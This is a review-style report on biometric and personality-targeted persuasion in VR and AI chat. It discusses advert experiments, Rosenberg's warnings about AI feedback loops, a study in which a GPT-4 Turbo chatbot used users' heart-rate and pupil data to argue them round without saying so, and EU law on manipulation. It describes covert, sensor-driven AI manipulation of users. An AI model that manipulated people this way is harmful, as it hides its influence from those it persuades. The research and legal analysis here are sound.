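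El Fraihi and colleagues ran live adverts with text tailored to men, women, young adults or people over 55. The share of people who engaged ranged from 5 points lower to 6 points higher than with a general-purpose text, with no consistent gain. Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people, so a difference would have to be roughly seven points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Delivery software distributed these adverts too. In a separate survey of 800 people, men, women and young adults most often preferred the general-purpose advert, although it had not performed measurably better in the live test.

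Personality matching seems to do better when studies measure people's opinions of adverts than when they measure behaviour. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) combined 53 experiments. According to a summary by the Advertising Research Foundation, personalised adverts improved attitudes and buying intentions on average, because people found them more relevant. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), political adverts matched to people's openness remained more persuasive even when a pop-up warned readers about targeting. But in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and Islambouli, 2026), adding Big Five traits to messages written by a language model did not improve 90 people's ratings of individual messages.

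A VR app could match a whole scene to the user's personality, giving an introvert a quiet showroom with one soft-spoken assistant and an extravert a crowded launch party. The trials described here used adverts, written messages and AI chats outside VR, so they do not show how much a matched scene would add. The closest evidence is Rahman and colleagues' test of a matched speaking style. They also cite earlier work by Ruijten, in which a system whose style matched the user's personality made a better impression but was no more persuasive.

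### What a wrong profile costs

A persuader who relies on sensor data will sometimes match the wrong message to a person. Suppose there are two types of people in equal numbers, and two messages, each suited to one type. Let *d* be the gain from a matched message over a mismatched one, and *a* the share of people whose type the profile gets right. A persuader using the profile gains *ad* on average over always sending the wrong message. One who chooses at random matches half the time and gains 0.5*d*. The profile is therefore worth

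*ad* − 0.5*d* = (*a* − 0.5)*d*.

The table applies this to the beauty adverts, where *d* was 53 purchases per million people, assuming the match caused the whole difference.

| Profile accuracy | Gain over choosing at random | Extra purchases per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.1*d* | 5 |
| 75% | 0.25*d* | 13 |
| 85% | 0.35*d* | 19 |
| 100% | 0.5*d* | 27 |

The more believable VR personality results imply an accuracy close to 60%, and at 60% a profile gives only a fifth of the gain that a perfect one would.

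The measured *d* is probably too low, because Matz and colleagues' own profiles contained errors. If a Like identifies a person's type correctly with probability *p*, some people in the "matched" group receive the wrong advert and some in the "mismatched" group receive the right one. The measured difference is then (2*p* − 1) times the true one. If *p* was 75%, the true *d* was about 106 purchases per million, and a new profile with 60% accuracy would add 11 purchases per million instead of 5. Matz and colleagues call their results conservative for a similar reason.

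Choosing between two messages at random is a weak comparison, though, because the persuader could instead send everyone a good generic message. Compared with that, a wrong profile may reduce persuasion more than a right one increases it. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested this in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* with donation appeals written by people and by GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model. Each appeal was generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to somebody with the opposite profile. Readers rated each appeal's persuasiveness from 1 to 7 and could give some of a ten-cent bonus to the charities.

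In the second of two experiments, with 642 people, the model's appeals scored 4.94 when generic, 4.93 when correctly tailored and 4.55 when wrongly tailored. But averaged over human and AI writers, correctly tailored appeals received the largest donations, at 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The next table uses these averages to estimate how tailored appeals would compare with generic ones if the profile were sometimes wrong.

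| Profile accuracy | Change in rating (1–7 scale) | Change in share of bonus donated |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.16 | +1.5 points |
| 85% | −0.07 | +2.2 points |
| 100% | −0.01 | +2.6 points |

A charity with a weak profile would get better ratings by sending everyone the generic appeal, but more donations by using the profile. The donation gain is small, since 1.5 percentage points of a ten-cent bonus is 0.15 cents. It is also uncertain, because tailored appeals did not raise significantly more than generic ones in the first experiment, which had 658 people. A real profiler's errors might do less harm than the wrong profiles Caffier and colleagues used, which reversed every characteristic, because a typical mistake would reverse only one or two.

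### Small gains across many people

A gain of five purchases per million hardly changes what any one person does. Even the best matched beauty adverts led to a purchase by only about one woman in 6,300. But advertisers care about total sales, and tailored text now costs almost nothing to write. If the beauty campaign had reached 100 million people using profiles that were right 60% of the time, it would have made about 530 more sales than the roughly 12,400 expected from choosing adverts at random, and its advertising cost per sale would have fallen by about 4%.

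Matz, Gladstone and Stillwell (2017) argue in *In a World of Big Data, Small Effects Can Still Matter*, a reply to critics of their research on spending and happiness, that small but reliable effects can in general be valuable. How much a small effect matters also depends on what the message promotes. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues give the example of casino adverts aimed at people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling, where each additional customer could lose far more than the price of a cosmetic. In politics, a message that changed one extra vote per thousand people would change 10,000 votes in an audience of ten million.

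Effects this small are hard to verify. To have an 80% chance of detecting five extra purchases per million, a randomised experiment would need about 140 million people, or about 35 million if the true gain were twice as large. Few companies have audiences that large, and an outside researcher would have little chance of confirming that such targeting worked.

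## Persuasion that adapts to live body signals

Live adaptation means changing a message or scene during an encounter in response to the person's reactions, without needing a stored profile. Salespeople do this when they drop a subject because the customer looks bored. Software in a headset could do the same using gaze, pupil size, facial movement or heart rate.

### The feedback loop

A system that adapts persuasion to live body signals works in a loop. It presents something, such as an argument or a product, and records how the person's signals change. It uses the change to infer whether the person is interested, bored or annoyed, adjusts what it presents next, and records again.

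Software that adapts its pitch to live body signals can work without a personality profile. Suppose a virtual car salesman talks about the engine and the customer's gaze drifts away. The software switches to safety, and the gaze comes back. The software only has to infer a passing state, such as interest, rather than a trait such as conscientiousness or extraversion, and it could delete all its data when the customer leaves.

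A system that adapts to live body signals can correct its mistakes during the conversation. For example, a system selling a car might judge from each reaction whether the customer cares more about the engine or about safety. If each judgment has a 60% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a majority vote over five reactions is right 68% of the time. Voting can't remove a repeated error, such as mistaking every puzzled stare for interest.

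The weakest step is inferring from the signal whether the persuasion is working. Somebody who looks intently at a salesman may be close to buying or may be preparing an objection.

### Rosenberg's argument

Louis Rosenberg, who developed an early augmented-reality system at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in the 1990s and now works at Unanimous AI, has warned about such loops for several years. In *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), he uses the term "AI Manipulation Problem" for the risk that conversational agents pursuing "targeted influence objectives" could talk people into buying products, believing misinformation or revealing personal data.

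*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) compares adaptive persuasion to a thermostat, which turns a heater on or off until the measured temperature matches the one the homeowner set. Here the person takes the place of the house, and a sponsor sets an "influence objective", such as getting the person to enter a shop. Cameras, microphones, eye trackers and perhaps heart-rate monitors or EEG serve as the thermometer. The controller is a generative AI system that changes what the person sees and hears, observes the reaction, and tries again.

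His main example is a coffeehouse. When a customer wearing augmented-reality glasses glances away, the system adds a photorealistic couple at the next table. The couple chat until gaze or expression shows that the customer is listening, then start praising a car they have bought. They say more about performance if the customer's attention rises when they mention the engine, and they drop the sound system if attention fades when they mention it. The customer never speaks to them and thinks the conversation is real.

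Rosenberg also lists disadvantages a person has against such an agent. The agent may have data on the person's interests and politics, while the person knows nothing about the agent. It may detect the person's emotions, while its own face and voice are invented. A platform can also record which tactics worked on someone and reuse them through a new character whom the person takes for a stranger. This last advantage depends on a stored profile, so a company could use the profile to choose an opening and the live feedback loop to adjust it.

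The thermostat comparison makes the loop easy to understand but makes it look more reliable than it is. A thermostat measures the temperature it controls, whereas a system using a headset has to guess what a person believes or will buy from their pupils, gaze and movement. These guesses can easily go wrong. In Rosenberg's own example, he suggests that the customer's pupils might contract when the couple say something provocative, but excitement usually widens them.

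Much of the loop would also work without sensors. A salesman learns more from a customer saying that a car is too expensive than he could from the customer's pupils, and any chatbot that answers objections already adapts to the person. Argyle and colleagues found that interactive conversations were not much more persuasive than a single generic message, which counts against the idea that adapting makes a large difference, although their chatbots did not use body signals. Rosenberg argues that loops of this kind could become the most effective form of targeted manipulation yet developed, but his chapter offers no experiment to support this.

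Rosenberg has recently extended his argument from headsets to all wearable AI. In a January essay, *AIs Are Not Jobsian Bicycles of the Mind*, Rosenberg (2026) argues that AI worn on the body is a prosthetic, not a tool. A bicycle amplifies what its rider does, whereas a voice in somebody's ear also influences what they decide to do. He would ban agents from forming closed loops to talk people into anything they had not explicitly asked for help with. Even when people had asked, he would allow such loops only for medical, health and educational uses they had opted in to.

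In his most recent statement, the VentureBeat opinion piece *What if the real risk of AI isn't deepfakes but daily whispers*, Rosenberg writes that a wearable assistant could receive an influence objective and adapt its conversation "to overcome any resistance" it detects. He thinks people may not notice when an assistant that usually helps them begins to work for a sponsor. He repeats that agents should not form control loops around users, this time without mentioning exceptions, and says agents should tell users whenever they begin promoting something for a third party.

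### An argument with a chatbot that reads the body

In *Sensed but Not Told*, published in November, Wei, Qu and colleagues at Adelaide University (2026) tested what body signals add to a conversation. They had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing an HP Reverb G2 Omnicept, a VR headset with a heart-rate sensor and cameras that measure the pupils. Because the sensors are part of the headset, participants could not tell from the equipment whether the chatbot was receiving their data.

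Participants first rated their agreement with 20 statements about AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media from 1 to 7. They each chose four topics on which they held a clear view. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo model, then argued the opposite view on each topic in a spoken conversation of six to eight minutes, speaking at most two sentences at a time. Participants saw a plain virtual scene with no avatar.

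In two of the four conversations, the model received a summary of the participant's signals with every turn. The summary gave the standard deviation of the heart rate and of each pupil's width between the chatbot's message and the participant's reply, and the participant's resting averages. The researchers also told the model to infer the participant's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. In the other two conversations, the model received neither the signals nor these instructions.

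Participants had two conversations, one of each kind, before they knew that the chatbot could read their signals. The experimenter then told them, and they had two more, again one of each kind. In one of the later conversations, they believed that the chatbot could read their signals when it was receiving none.

Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it, a difference of 1.42 points (95% CI 0.66 to 2.17). Even with sensing, the average rating was below the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not find the chatbot very persuasive. After the disclosure, the difference shrank to 0.33 points (CI −0.11 to 0.78), which is compatible with no difference.

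The researchers also compared participants' opinions before and after each conversation. They left out three conversations in which the participant started at the neutral midpoint, because the chatbot had no opposite side to take. The table covers the other 93 conversations, some held before the disclosure and some after.

| | Moved towards the chatbot | No change | Moved away |
|---|---|---|---|
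| With sensing | 25 (53%) | 16 (34%) | 6 (13%) |
| Without sensing | 12 (26%) | 28 (61%) | 6 (13%) |

Sensing doubled the share of conversations that moved people towards the chatbot's position and left the share that moved them away unchanged. On average, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with sensing (interval 0.06 to 1.07). People who start with clear views have more room to drift towards the middle than away from it, so some movement is likely in any design like this one. That drift should affect conversations with and without sensing equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

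The effect is large enough to be a reason for caution. On a seven-point scale, 0.57 points is about 9.5% of the range. In the large British trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, a whole conversation with a model told to be as persuasive as possible had a slightly smaller effect. The topics and scales differed, but it would be surprising if a few numbers about heart rate and pupils added that much. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it, and the lower end of the Adelaide interval is only 1% of the scale.

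### Body signals or a different prompt

The sensing conversations differed from the others in two ways: the model received the participant's signals, and it had an instruction to infer the participant's state and adapt to it. Participants may have responded to accurate inferences about their state, or to a change in style that the instruction would have caused regardless of the signals.

The transcripts show that the chatbot's style changed with sensing, as it asserted more and asked fewer questions. An average of 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% without sensing, and conversations were 0.77 turns shorter on average. If people find a confident chatbot more persuasive, a company could get the same benefit without sensing by telling the chatbot to be confident with everyone.

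In a preliminary test, researchers took 63 statements from five people, each paired with a raised heart rate and an emotion the person had reported. They had the model reply with or without the signals and with or without the instruction to use them. Four researchers who did not know which version they were reading then judged whether each reply adapted to the person's emotion.

| What the model received | Judgements that found adaptation |
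|---|---|
| Signals and instruction | 251 of 252 |
| Instruction only | 38 of 252 |
| Signals only | 7 of 252 |
| Neither | 18 of 252 |

The instruction had little visible effect without signals, so the wording of the prompt alone is less likely to explain the main result. But the judges were looking for signs of adaptation, and a model told to adapt to numbers will probably do so whether or not the numbers are right. If it writes as though a calm participant were tense, the reply still looks adapted. Wei and colleagues state that their result is not evidence that the chatbot recognised emotions accurately, and that the signals and the instruction jointly shaped its replies.

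A sham-signal control would separate the two explanations. The chatbot would receive the same instruction and the same kind of numbers, but the numbers would come from another participant's recording. Participants would not be told about the swap, and nothing in the prompt would indicate it. If the chatbot persuaded people more with real signals than with sham ones, the individual's own signals would be adding to its persuasiveness. If real and sham signals worked equally well, and both worked better than no sensing, the gain would come from the style that the prompt and numbers produce together.

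Such an experiment would need more people than the original, because part of the 1.42 points may come from style. Assuming the ratings vary as much as they did in Adelaide, an 80% chance of detecting the contribution of accurate signals would require about 50 people if the signals caused half the effect, and about 200 if they caused a quarter.

### What disclosure changed

The disclosure always came halfway through, because participants could not go back to being unaware. Any change in the second half might come from the disclosure or from another factor, such as boredom with the chatbot. To check for a gradual decline, the researchers fitted a model with both a steady trend and a sudden change at the midpoint. Average ratings, adjusted for sensing, were 2.84 and 3.24 in the first two conversations and 1.96 and 2.12 in the last two. This looks more like a sudden drop than a slow decline,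 but four conversations can't establish what caused it.

Unlike with ratings, the researchers found no clear evidence that sensing changed opinions less after the disclosure, although with 24 people they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants may have thought less of the chatbot once they knew about its sensors but still been influenced by it. One participant who knew about the sensing said of the chatbot, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

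Other studies of manipulative chatbots make a similar distinction. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a separate program that alerts people to manipulative tactics during a chat, and its exploratory analyses suggest that recognising manipulation and resisting it do not always occur together. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) found that making manipulation visible can affect how much a chatbot influences people and how they judge it. If people rate a chatbot lower after a warning, that is therefore weak evidence that the warning protected them.

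To separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of order, a study would need a second group of participants who learn about the sensing either at the start or only at the end. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend varying disclosure between participants.

The researchers list three other limitations. Each participant discussed a different topic in each condition, so some of the difference between conditions could arise because people change their minds more easily on some topics. The 24 participants were aged 18 to 40 and were recruited through university channels. The researchers tested only GPT-4 Turbo, which is much older than the strongest models of late 2026. A newer model might make better use of the signals, or might be so persuasive without them that they add less. The experiment measured opinions only immediately after each conversation, so it doesn't show whether the changes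 lasted or affected participants' behavior.

### Choices timed to gaze

Software could also use gaze to influence a decision without adapting any message. In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (2015), Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues played participants statements such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and showed two answers on a screen, such as "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each answer. After a short time the answers disappeared and the computer asked the participant to choose.

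In the first experiment, with 20 people, the computer asked for a decision once a participant had looked at one answer for at least three-quarters of a second and at the other for at least a quarter. In 59.6% of cases, people chose the answer they had looked at longer, which shows that gaze reflects a developing decision. In the second experiment, with another 20 people, the computer picked a target answer at random before each question and waited to ask until the participant had looked at the target longer than the other answer. People chose the target 58.2% of the time. Everyone saw the same two answers to each question, and in interviews afterwards none of the participants in the second experiment had noticed a connection between their gaze and the prompts.

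The third experiment, with 21 people, let participants answer early if they had already decided, and they did so in 21% of cases. In the rest, they chose the target 55.4% of the time. Pärnamets and colleagues suggested that portable eyewear could be used to time interventions on shoppers in the same way.

A standard model of decision-making explains how timing might have this effect. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that moves back and forth between two options until the person commits. While somebody looks at one option, the total moves towards it at each moment by

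*d*(*A*₁ − θ*A*₂) + noise,

where *A*₁ is the value the person places on the option they are looking at, *A*₂ the value of the other, and *d* the speed at which evidence builds up. The factor θ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of the option they aren't looking at. If the two options have equal value, the total drifts towards whichever one the person is looking at, so an interruption at that moment favours it. But if *A*₁ is smaller than θ*A*₂, the total moves away from the option even while the person looks at it. With θ at 0.3, this happens when the other option is worth more than about 3.3 times as much to them. Timing should therefore affect people who are nearly undecided and have little effect on people with firm views.

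Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley repeated the experiment in 2018 with some changes. According to Falandays and Spivey's *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* (2020), Newell and Le Pelley found the bias for certain perceptual judgements but not for moral ones, and argued that the original moral result came from the way that study excluded some of its data. If a participant had not looked at both answers for long enough within three seconds, the computer asked for a choice anyway, and the original analysis omitted these timed-out questions. They made up 16% of the total, according to a later review, *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*.

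This can produce an apparent bias even when timing has no effect on choices. Suppose a participant already has a preferred answer to each of 100 questions and always chooses it, and the target is the preferred answer in 50 of them. The participant looks at preferred answers longer, so questions where the target is not the preferred answer run out of time more often.

| | Prompted by gaze | Timed out |
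|---|---|---|
| Target is the preferred answer | 45 | 5 |
| Target is the other answer | 30 | 20 |
| Share choosing the target | 60% | 20% |

The participant chose the target on 50 of the 100 questions, but researchers who dropped the timed-out questions would calculate a rate of 60% and attribute it to the timing.

Falandays and Spivey then ran their own version with 56 students and found nearly the same pattern. On moral questions, participants chose the target 62.7% of the time when timed-out questions were excluded, 20.2% of the time on the timed-out questions, and 52.3% of the time overall. The overall figure was above chance in a simple one-sided test, but not in an analysis that allowed for differences between people and questions. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from excluding the timed-out questions, and the remaining effect is about two percentage points.

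They nevertheless see their result as consistent with the original, in which the effect shrank but remained statistically significant when the timed-out questions were included. They suggest that Newell and Le Pelley's participants may have held firmer views, since the questions had not been chosen to leave that population undecided. Falandays and Spivey used moral questions on which a pilot group had split roughly evenly. But an even split doesn't mean that each person was undecided, since half may have been certain of one answer and half of the other.

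Steering people's eyes may work better than waiting for them to look. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* describes an experiment by Shimojo and colleagues in which people judged which of two faces was more attractive. Making them turn their eyes towards one face more often shifted preference towards it by about 10%. Showing that face for longer without the eye movements had no such effect. A VR designer can easily draw people's eyes by moving or lighting an object, without an eye tracker.

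Timed prompts would probably have less effect in a shop than in these experiments. Participants had three seconds to pick one of two answers and could not change it. A shopper can ignore the prompt, look at the product again or remove it from the basket before paying.

### Copied movements and blended faces

People tend to like others who subtly copy their gestures, which psychologists call the chameleon effect. Bailenson and Yee (2005), in *Digital chameleons*, tested whether a computer-controlled character could benefit from this effect. Participants in VR listened to the character present an argument while it either repeated their own head movements four seconds later or replayed those of another participant. The character that copied them was more persuasive, and participants rated its personality more favourably.

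This experiment had a kind of control that the Adelaide experiment lacked. Both groups saw a character that moved its head in a natural human way, so the difference had to come from whose movements it copied. The software doesn't infer anything about the person, such as whether a nod means agreement, and it uses only head movement, which every VR headset tracks. Bailenson and Yee warned that designers could make such mimicry as subtle or as obvious as they liked, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

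Later results were weaker. In *Virtual Interpersonal Touch and Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2007) had pairs of people greet each other through a mechanical joystick that recorded and replayed handshakes. One person in each pair unknowingly received their own handshake back. Men liked mimicking partners more than women did.

Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton tested the effect of mimicry in two VR experiments in 2016. In the first, 50 people felt more rapport with characters that copied their head and torso movements than with characters that didn't. In the second, which had 40 participants and an analysis plan registered in advance, copying had no effect on rapport or trust. Neither experiment measured persuasion, but mimicry is usually thought to persuade by increasing liking and trust. The original finding that mimicry persuades may depend on details of the character or argument,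 or the true effect may be smaller than first reported.

A character can also resemble the person it is talking to. Rosenberg warns that an avatar could include hints of the user's features to gain their trust, and wants a ban on the practice. The best evidence that resemblance persuades comes from still photographs of politicians. Jeremy Bailenson, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues (2008) blended candidates' faces with those of individual American voters, who did not notice. Voters preferred unfamiliar candidates who had been made to look like them. When the candidates were George W. Bush and John Kerry, a week before the 2004 election, the blending swayed independents and weak partisans but not strong partisans. In a third experiment, party and policy mattered much more than facial resemblance.

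Blending a user's face into another face requires a picture of the user but no live signal. An app that receives only facial movement values could copy a user's smile but not reconstruct their face. A profile photograph would be enough for blending, however, and many users have already put one online.

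## When influence counts as manipulation, and what the law covers

A virtual salesman might change the subject when a customer's gaze drifts, or wait until the customer is too tired to argue. Both tactics adapt to the customer's body, but many people would call only the second manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what separates the two, and lawmakers have written their own rules, mostly with fingerprints and online shops in mind.

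### Persuasion, nudging, deception and manipulation

In 2019 the technology ethicists Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum set out an account of manipulation that has become influential in debates about the internet. They start from persuasion, which means openly giving people reasons or incentives to weigh for themselves, as a salesman does when he shows a customer crash-test results or offers a discount. Coercion removes every acceptable alternative, as a robber does with a gun, but the victim still understands the situation and decides to comply. Deception means causing false beliefs, for instance by falsely telling a customer that somebody else is about to buy the last car.

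Nudging, a term from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, means arranging a choice so that people are predictably more likely to pick one option, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. For example, a canteen can nudge its customers towards fruit by putting it at eye level.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as deliberately hidden influence on another person's decision. Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses in how people decide, such as guilt or the habit of overrating whatever comes easily to mind, and this works better when they know the particular person's weaknesses. But the definition requires only that the influence be hidden. Nearly all deception therefore counts as manipulation, while a nudge counts only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness.

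An influence can be hidden even from people who know that someone is trying to influence them. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet may not know how it affects them, but they can guess who put it there and why. If they learned that alcohol companies had bribed officials to print it, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, they would rightly feel manipulated. Similarly, a car buyer knows that the salesman wants to make a sale but normally assumes that he can't measure the buyer's pupils.

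Manipulation in this sense can also lead to good decisions. Suppose someone wants to drink less, and their friends secretly arrange for them to come across articles about the calories in alcohol. If it works, the friends have manipulated this person into drinking less, which the person already wanted to do.

### Manipulation in the open

Not everyone accepts that manipulation has to be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, discusses a worker who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again so that the colleague will lose a promotion. In another example, an expert in online advertising sees more and more adverts for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows why she is seeing them but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

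Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they try to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person any reasons there may be for it. A car salesman who uses whichever line works is manipulative on this account, even if he admits doing so and even if the car would suit the customer well.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum had already considered the tempted alcoholic. They argued that a person who knows about the temptation either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it but gives in, which makes it persuasion by bad reasons. This division seems too simple for headsets, because a tired person can often resist a sales pitch, but only with more effort than usual.

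Klenk's other main objection is that, if manipulation must be hidden, a salesman's flattery isn't manipulation when the customer sees through it. The salesman behaves the same way in either case, so Klenk thinks the definition wrongly depends on the victim. The definition also encourages governments to teach customers to be more alert instead of restraining salesmen.

Susser and colleagues partly answer this by also defining manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The distinction matters for body signals because it is hard to prove that a sensor-driven sales pitch changed what customers did. A regulator that had to prove the pitch worked would rarely win a case, but it could show that the practice was hidden and aimed at a weakness.

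Klenk's account has the opposite problem, because it covers too much. A parent who gets a toddler to bed by making bedtime a game is influencing the child carelessly in his sense. Klenk accepts this because he uses "manipulation" descriptively and treats whether it is wrong as a separate question. Anyone who wants to ban careless influence therefore also needs a theory of when it does harm.

### Four cases

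A horror game estimates fear from the player's heart rate and pupils and sends in a monster whenever the player calms down. The player came to be frightened, so the influence isn't hidden, provided the player also knows about the sensors. Klenk's definition covers the game, since its designers want players to feel fear and don't care whether the monsters reveal any reason to be afraid, but few people would object. A version that offers a paid weapon when fear peaks is manipulative under both accounts. The player now has to decide whether to spend money, and the designers chose that moment because panicked players are more likely to buy.

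A therapy program for people afraid of heights raises a virtual platform when the patient's distress falls and lowers it when distress rises. If a clinician has explained this, nothing is hidden. The method also gives patients a reason to be less afraid, because they learn that nothing bad happens. But if the program used its distress readings to pick the best moment to ask for a subscription renewal, it would be manipulative on both accounts, even if continuing would benefit the patient.

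A sales agent could wait until a customer shows signs of fatigue before making its offer. *Privacy Implications of Eye Tracking in Mixed Reality* (Hosfelt and Shadowen, 2020) describes similar possibilities, such as advertisers detecting from a buyer's pupils that they are wavering and then improving the offer, or telling anxious users that a deal is running out. The improved offer is open and gives the buyer a genuine reason to accept, but the pupil reading that triggered it is hidden. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the phishing study by Xu and Rajivan found no significant effect of fatigue.

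If tiredness makes no difference to what customers buy, the agent has not manipulated anyone in Susser and colleagues' strict sense, though it may still be engaging in a manipulative practice. Klenk counts the attempt alone as manipulation.

The two accounts disagree most about an adaptive advert that the user knows about. If a notice explains that the advert changes in response to eye movements, and the user understands this, the influence is no longer hidden. A vague line about "personalised experiences" wouldn't be enough, because the user couldn't work out from it how the advert was influencing them.

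For Klenk, the answer depends on how the company chose the changes. An advert that shows crash-test results to somebody who keeps looking at the airbags helps that person see a reason to buy. One that tries out faces and music until the person's gaze stops wandering is careless, with or without a notice. Software trained only to increase sales will usually be careless in this way, because its training takes no account of whether customers learn anything. In the Adelaide experiment, telling participants about the sensors did not clearly reduce the effect of sensing on their opinions, which is a reason to doubt that a notice removes the influence.

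### Biometric psychography

In 2020 the lawyer Brittan Heller proposed the term "biometric psychography" for using body data to find out what interests a person, rather than to identify them. The term combines biometrics, the measurement of bodies, with psychographics, a marketing term for data on people's interests, opinions and attitudes. The method needs a record of the body's reactions and of what the person was reacting to, and a VR system has both.

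Identity is often the less valuable part, because a platform usually knows who its users are from their accounts and payments. It lacks a list of what makes each user's pupils widen. Heller also pointed out that people can't easily censor such reactions, since many are involuntary.

Heller's main legal point was that American biometric laws leave most of this data unprotected. These laws list a few physical measurements, such as fingerprints and iris scans, and cover data derived from them only when someone uses it to identify a person. They may therefore not cover a company that uses eye movements to guess what somebody likes or fears.

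In some examples, Heller claims more for the signals than the evidence supports, such as that seven distinct emotions can be inferred from facial movements. But the legal gap exists even when the inferences are wrong, because companies can still act on them.

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also focuses on identity. Article 4 defines biometric data as data that results from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 gives biometric data special protection only when it is processed to identify somebody. Gaze recordings can identify people, but an app that uses them only to guess preferences isn't processing them for that purpose.

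The gap is smaller than in the United States because the GDPR also protects ordinary personal data. A gaze recording linked to an account is personal data, and so is an extraversion score calculated from it, even if the score is wrong. The company needs a legal basis for using either. For targeted advertising this is typically consent, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 3 Personalized Advertising and Pricing*. People can withdraw consent at any time and object to profiling for direct marketing. Extra transparency duties apply only to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, so they are unlikely to cover an advert for crisps.

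Article 9 also protects data on sensitive subjects such as health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, but personality isn't on the list. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' published declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that the list covers data from which others can indirectly deduce a sensitive fact. An app that infers an anxiety disorder from gaze would therefore probably be handling health data. Scoring users on neuroticism probably wouldn't count, even though psychologists treat proneness to anxiety as part of that trait.

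### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, defines biometric data more broadly and does not require that the data can identify a person. Gaze, pupil size and facial movement values can all qualify, so some of the Act's rules apply to inferences about what people feel.

The EU AI Act's bans on certain practices took effect on 2 February 2025. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the system aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

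The introductory notes to the Act list virtual reality as a technology that could make such manipulation easier, because it gives more control over what people see and hear. The notes also cover techniques that people know about but cannot resist, so on this point the law is closer to Klenk's view than to that of Susser and colleagues. They exclude ordinary lawful advertising and properly conducted medical treatment.

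The condition that a person's decision was changed is hard to prove for the same reason that susceptibility is hard to measure, and usually only the company can run the necessary experiment. The requirement of significant harm is another obstacle. Persuading a tired customer to take out a loan they can't afford might meet it, but selling them a puzzle game they don't want would not.

The second ban covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too requires a distortion of behaviour and significant harm. The list doesn't include personality or tiredness. The European Commission's guidelines on the bans, published in February 2025, aren't binding on courts. Under them, extreme poverty is a relevant situation, and some temporary circumstances, such as unemployment, can count. The guidelines exclude loneliness because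 anyone can experience it, though exploiting it might still fall under the first ban. By the same reasoning, the second ban doesn't cover targeting neurotic or agreeable people unless they also belong to a listed group.

Another ban prohibits AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It stops an employer from using VR training to check which employees look bored, but it does not apply to a shop that checks its customers. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, so software that predicts from gaze that a shopper is about to buy probably counts. However, the introductory notes exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, and give systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers as an example. The sales agent that waits until a customer is tired may therefore not count as an emotion recognition system.

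Since August 2026, companies that use emotion recognition outside work and education have had to tell the people exposed to it. Emotion recognition also counts as high-risk, which brings stricter requirements such as testing and human oversight, but lawmakers have postponed those requirements by 16 months, to December 2027.

The Act also bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This rule does not ban sorting them into introverts and extraverts.

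An amending regulation added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026)). According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, they cover sexual images of real people made without their consent and child sexual abuse material. They do not change the rules on manipulation. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reported no known formal enforcement action against any banned practice as of April.

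### European consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law has no general requirement of significant harm, so it may be more useful against everyday sales tactics. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive selling. False claims that an offer is about to end, including fake countdowns, are always illegal, whether or not software chose who sees them.

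The directive also gives extra protection to groups who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably foresee that vulnerability. Credulity is the closest that EU law comes to recognising susceptibility as a trait. A shop that scored its customers for gullibility would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen their vulnerability.

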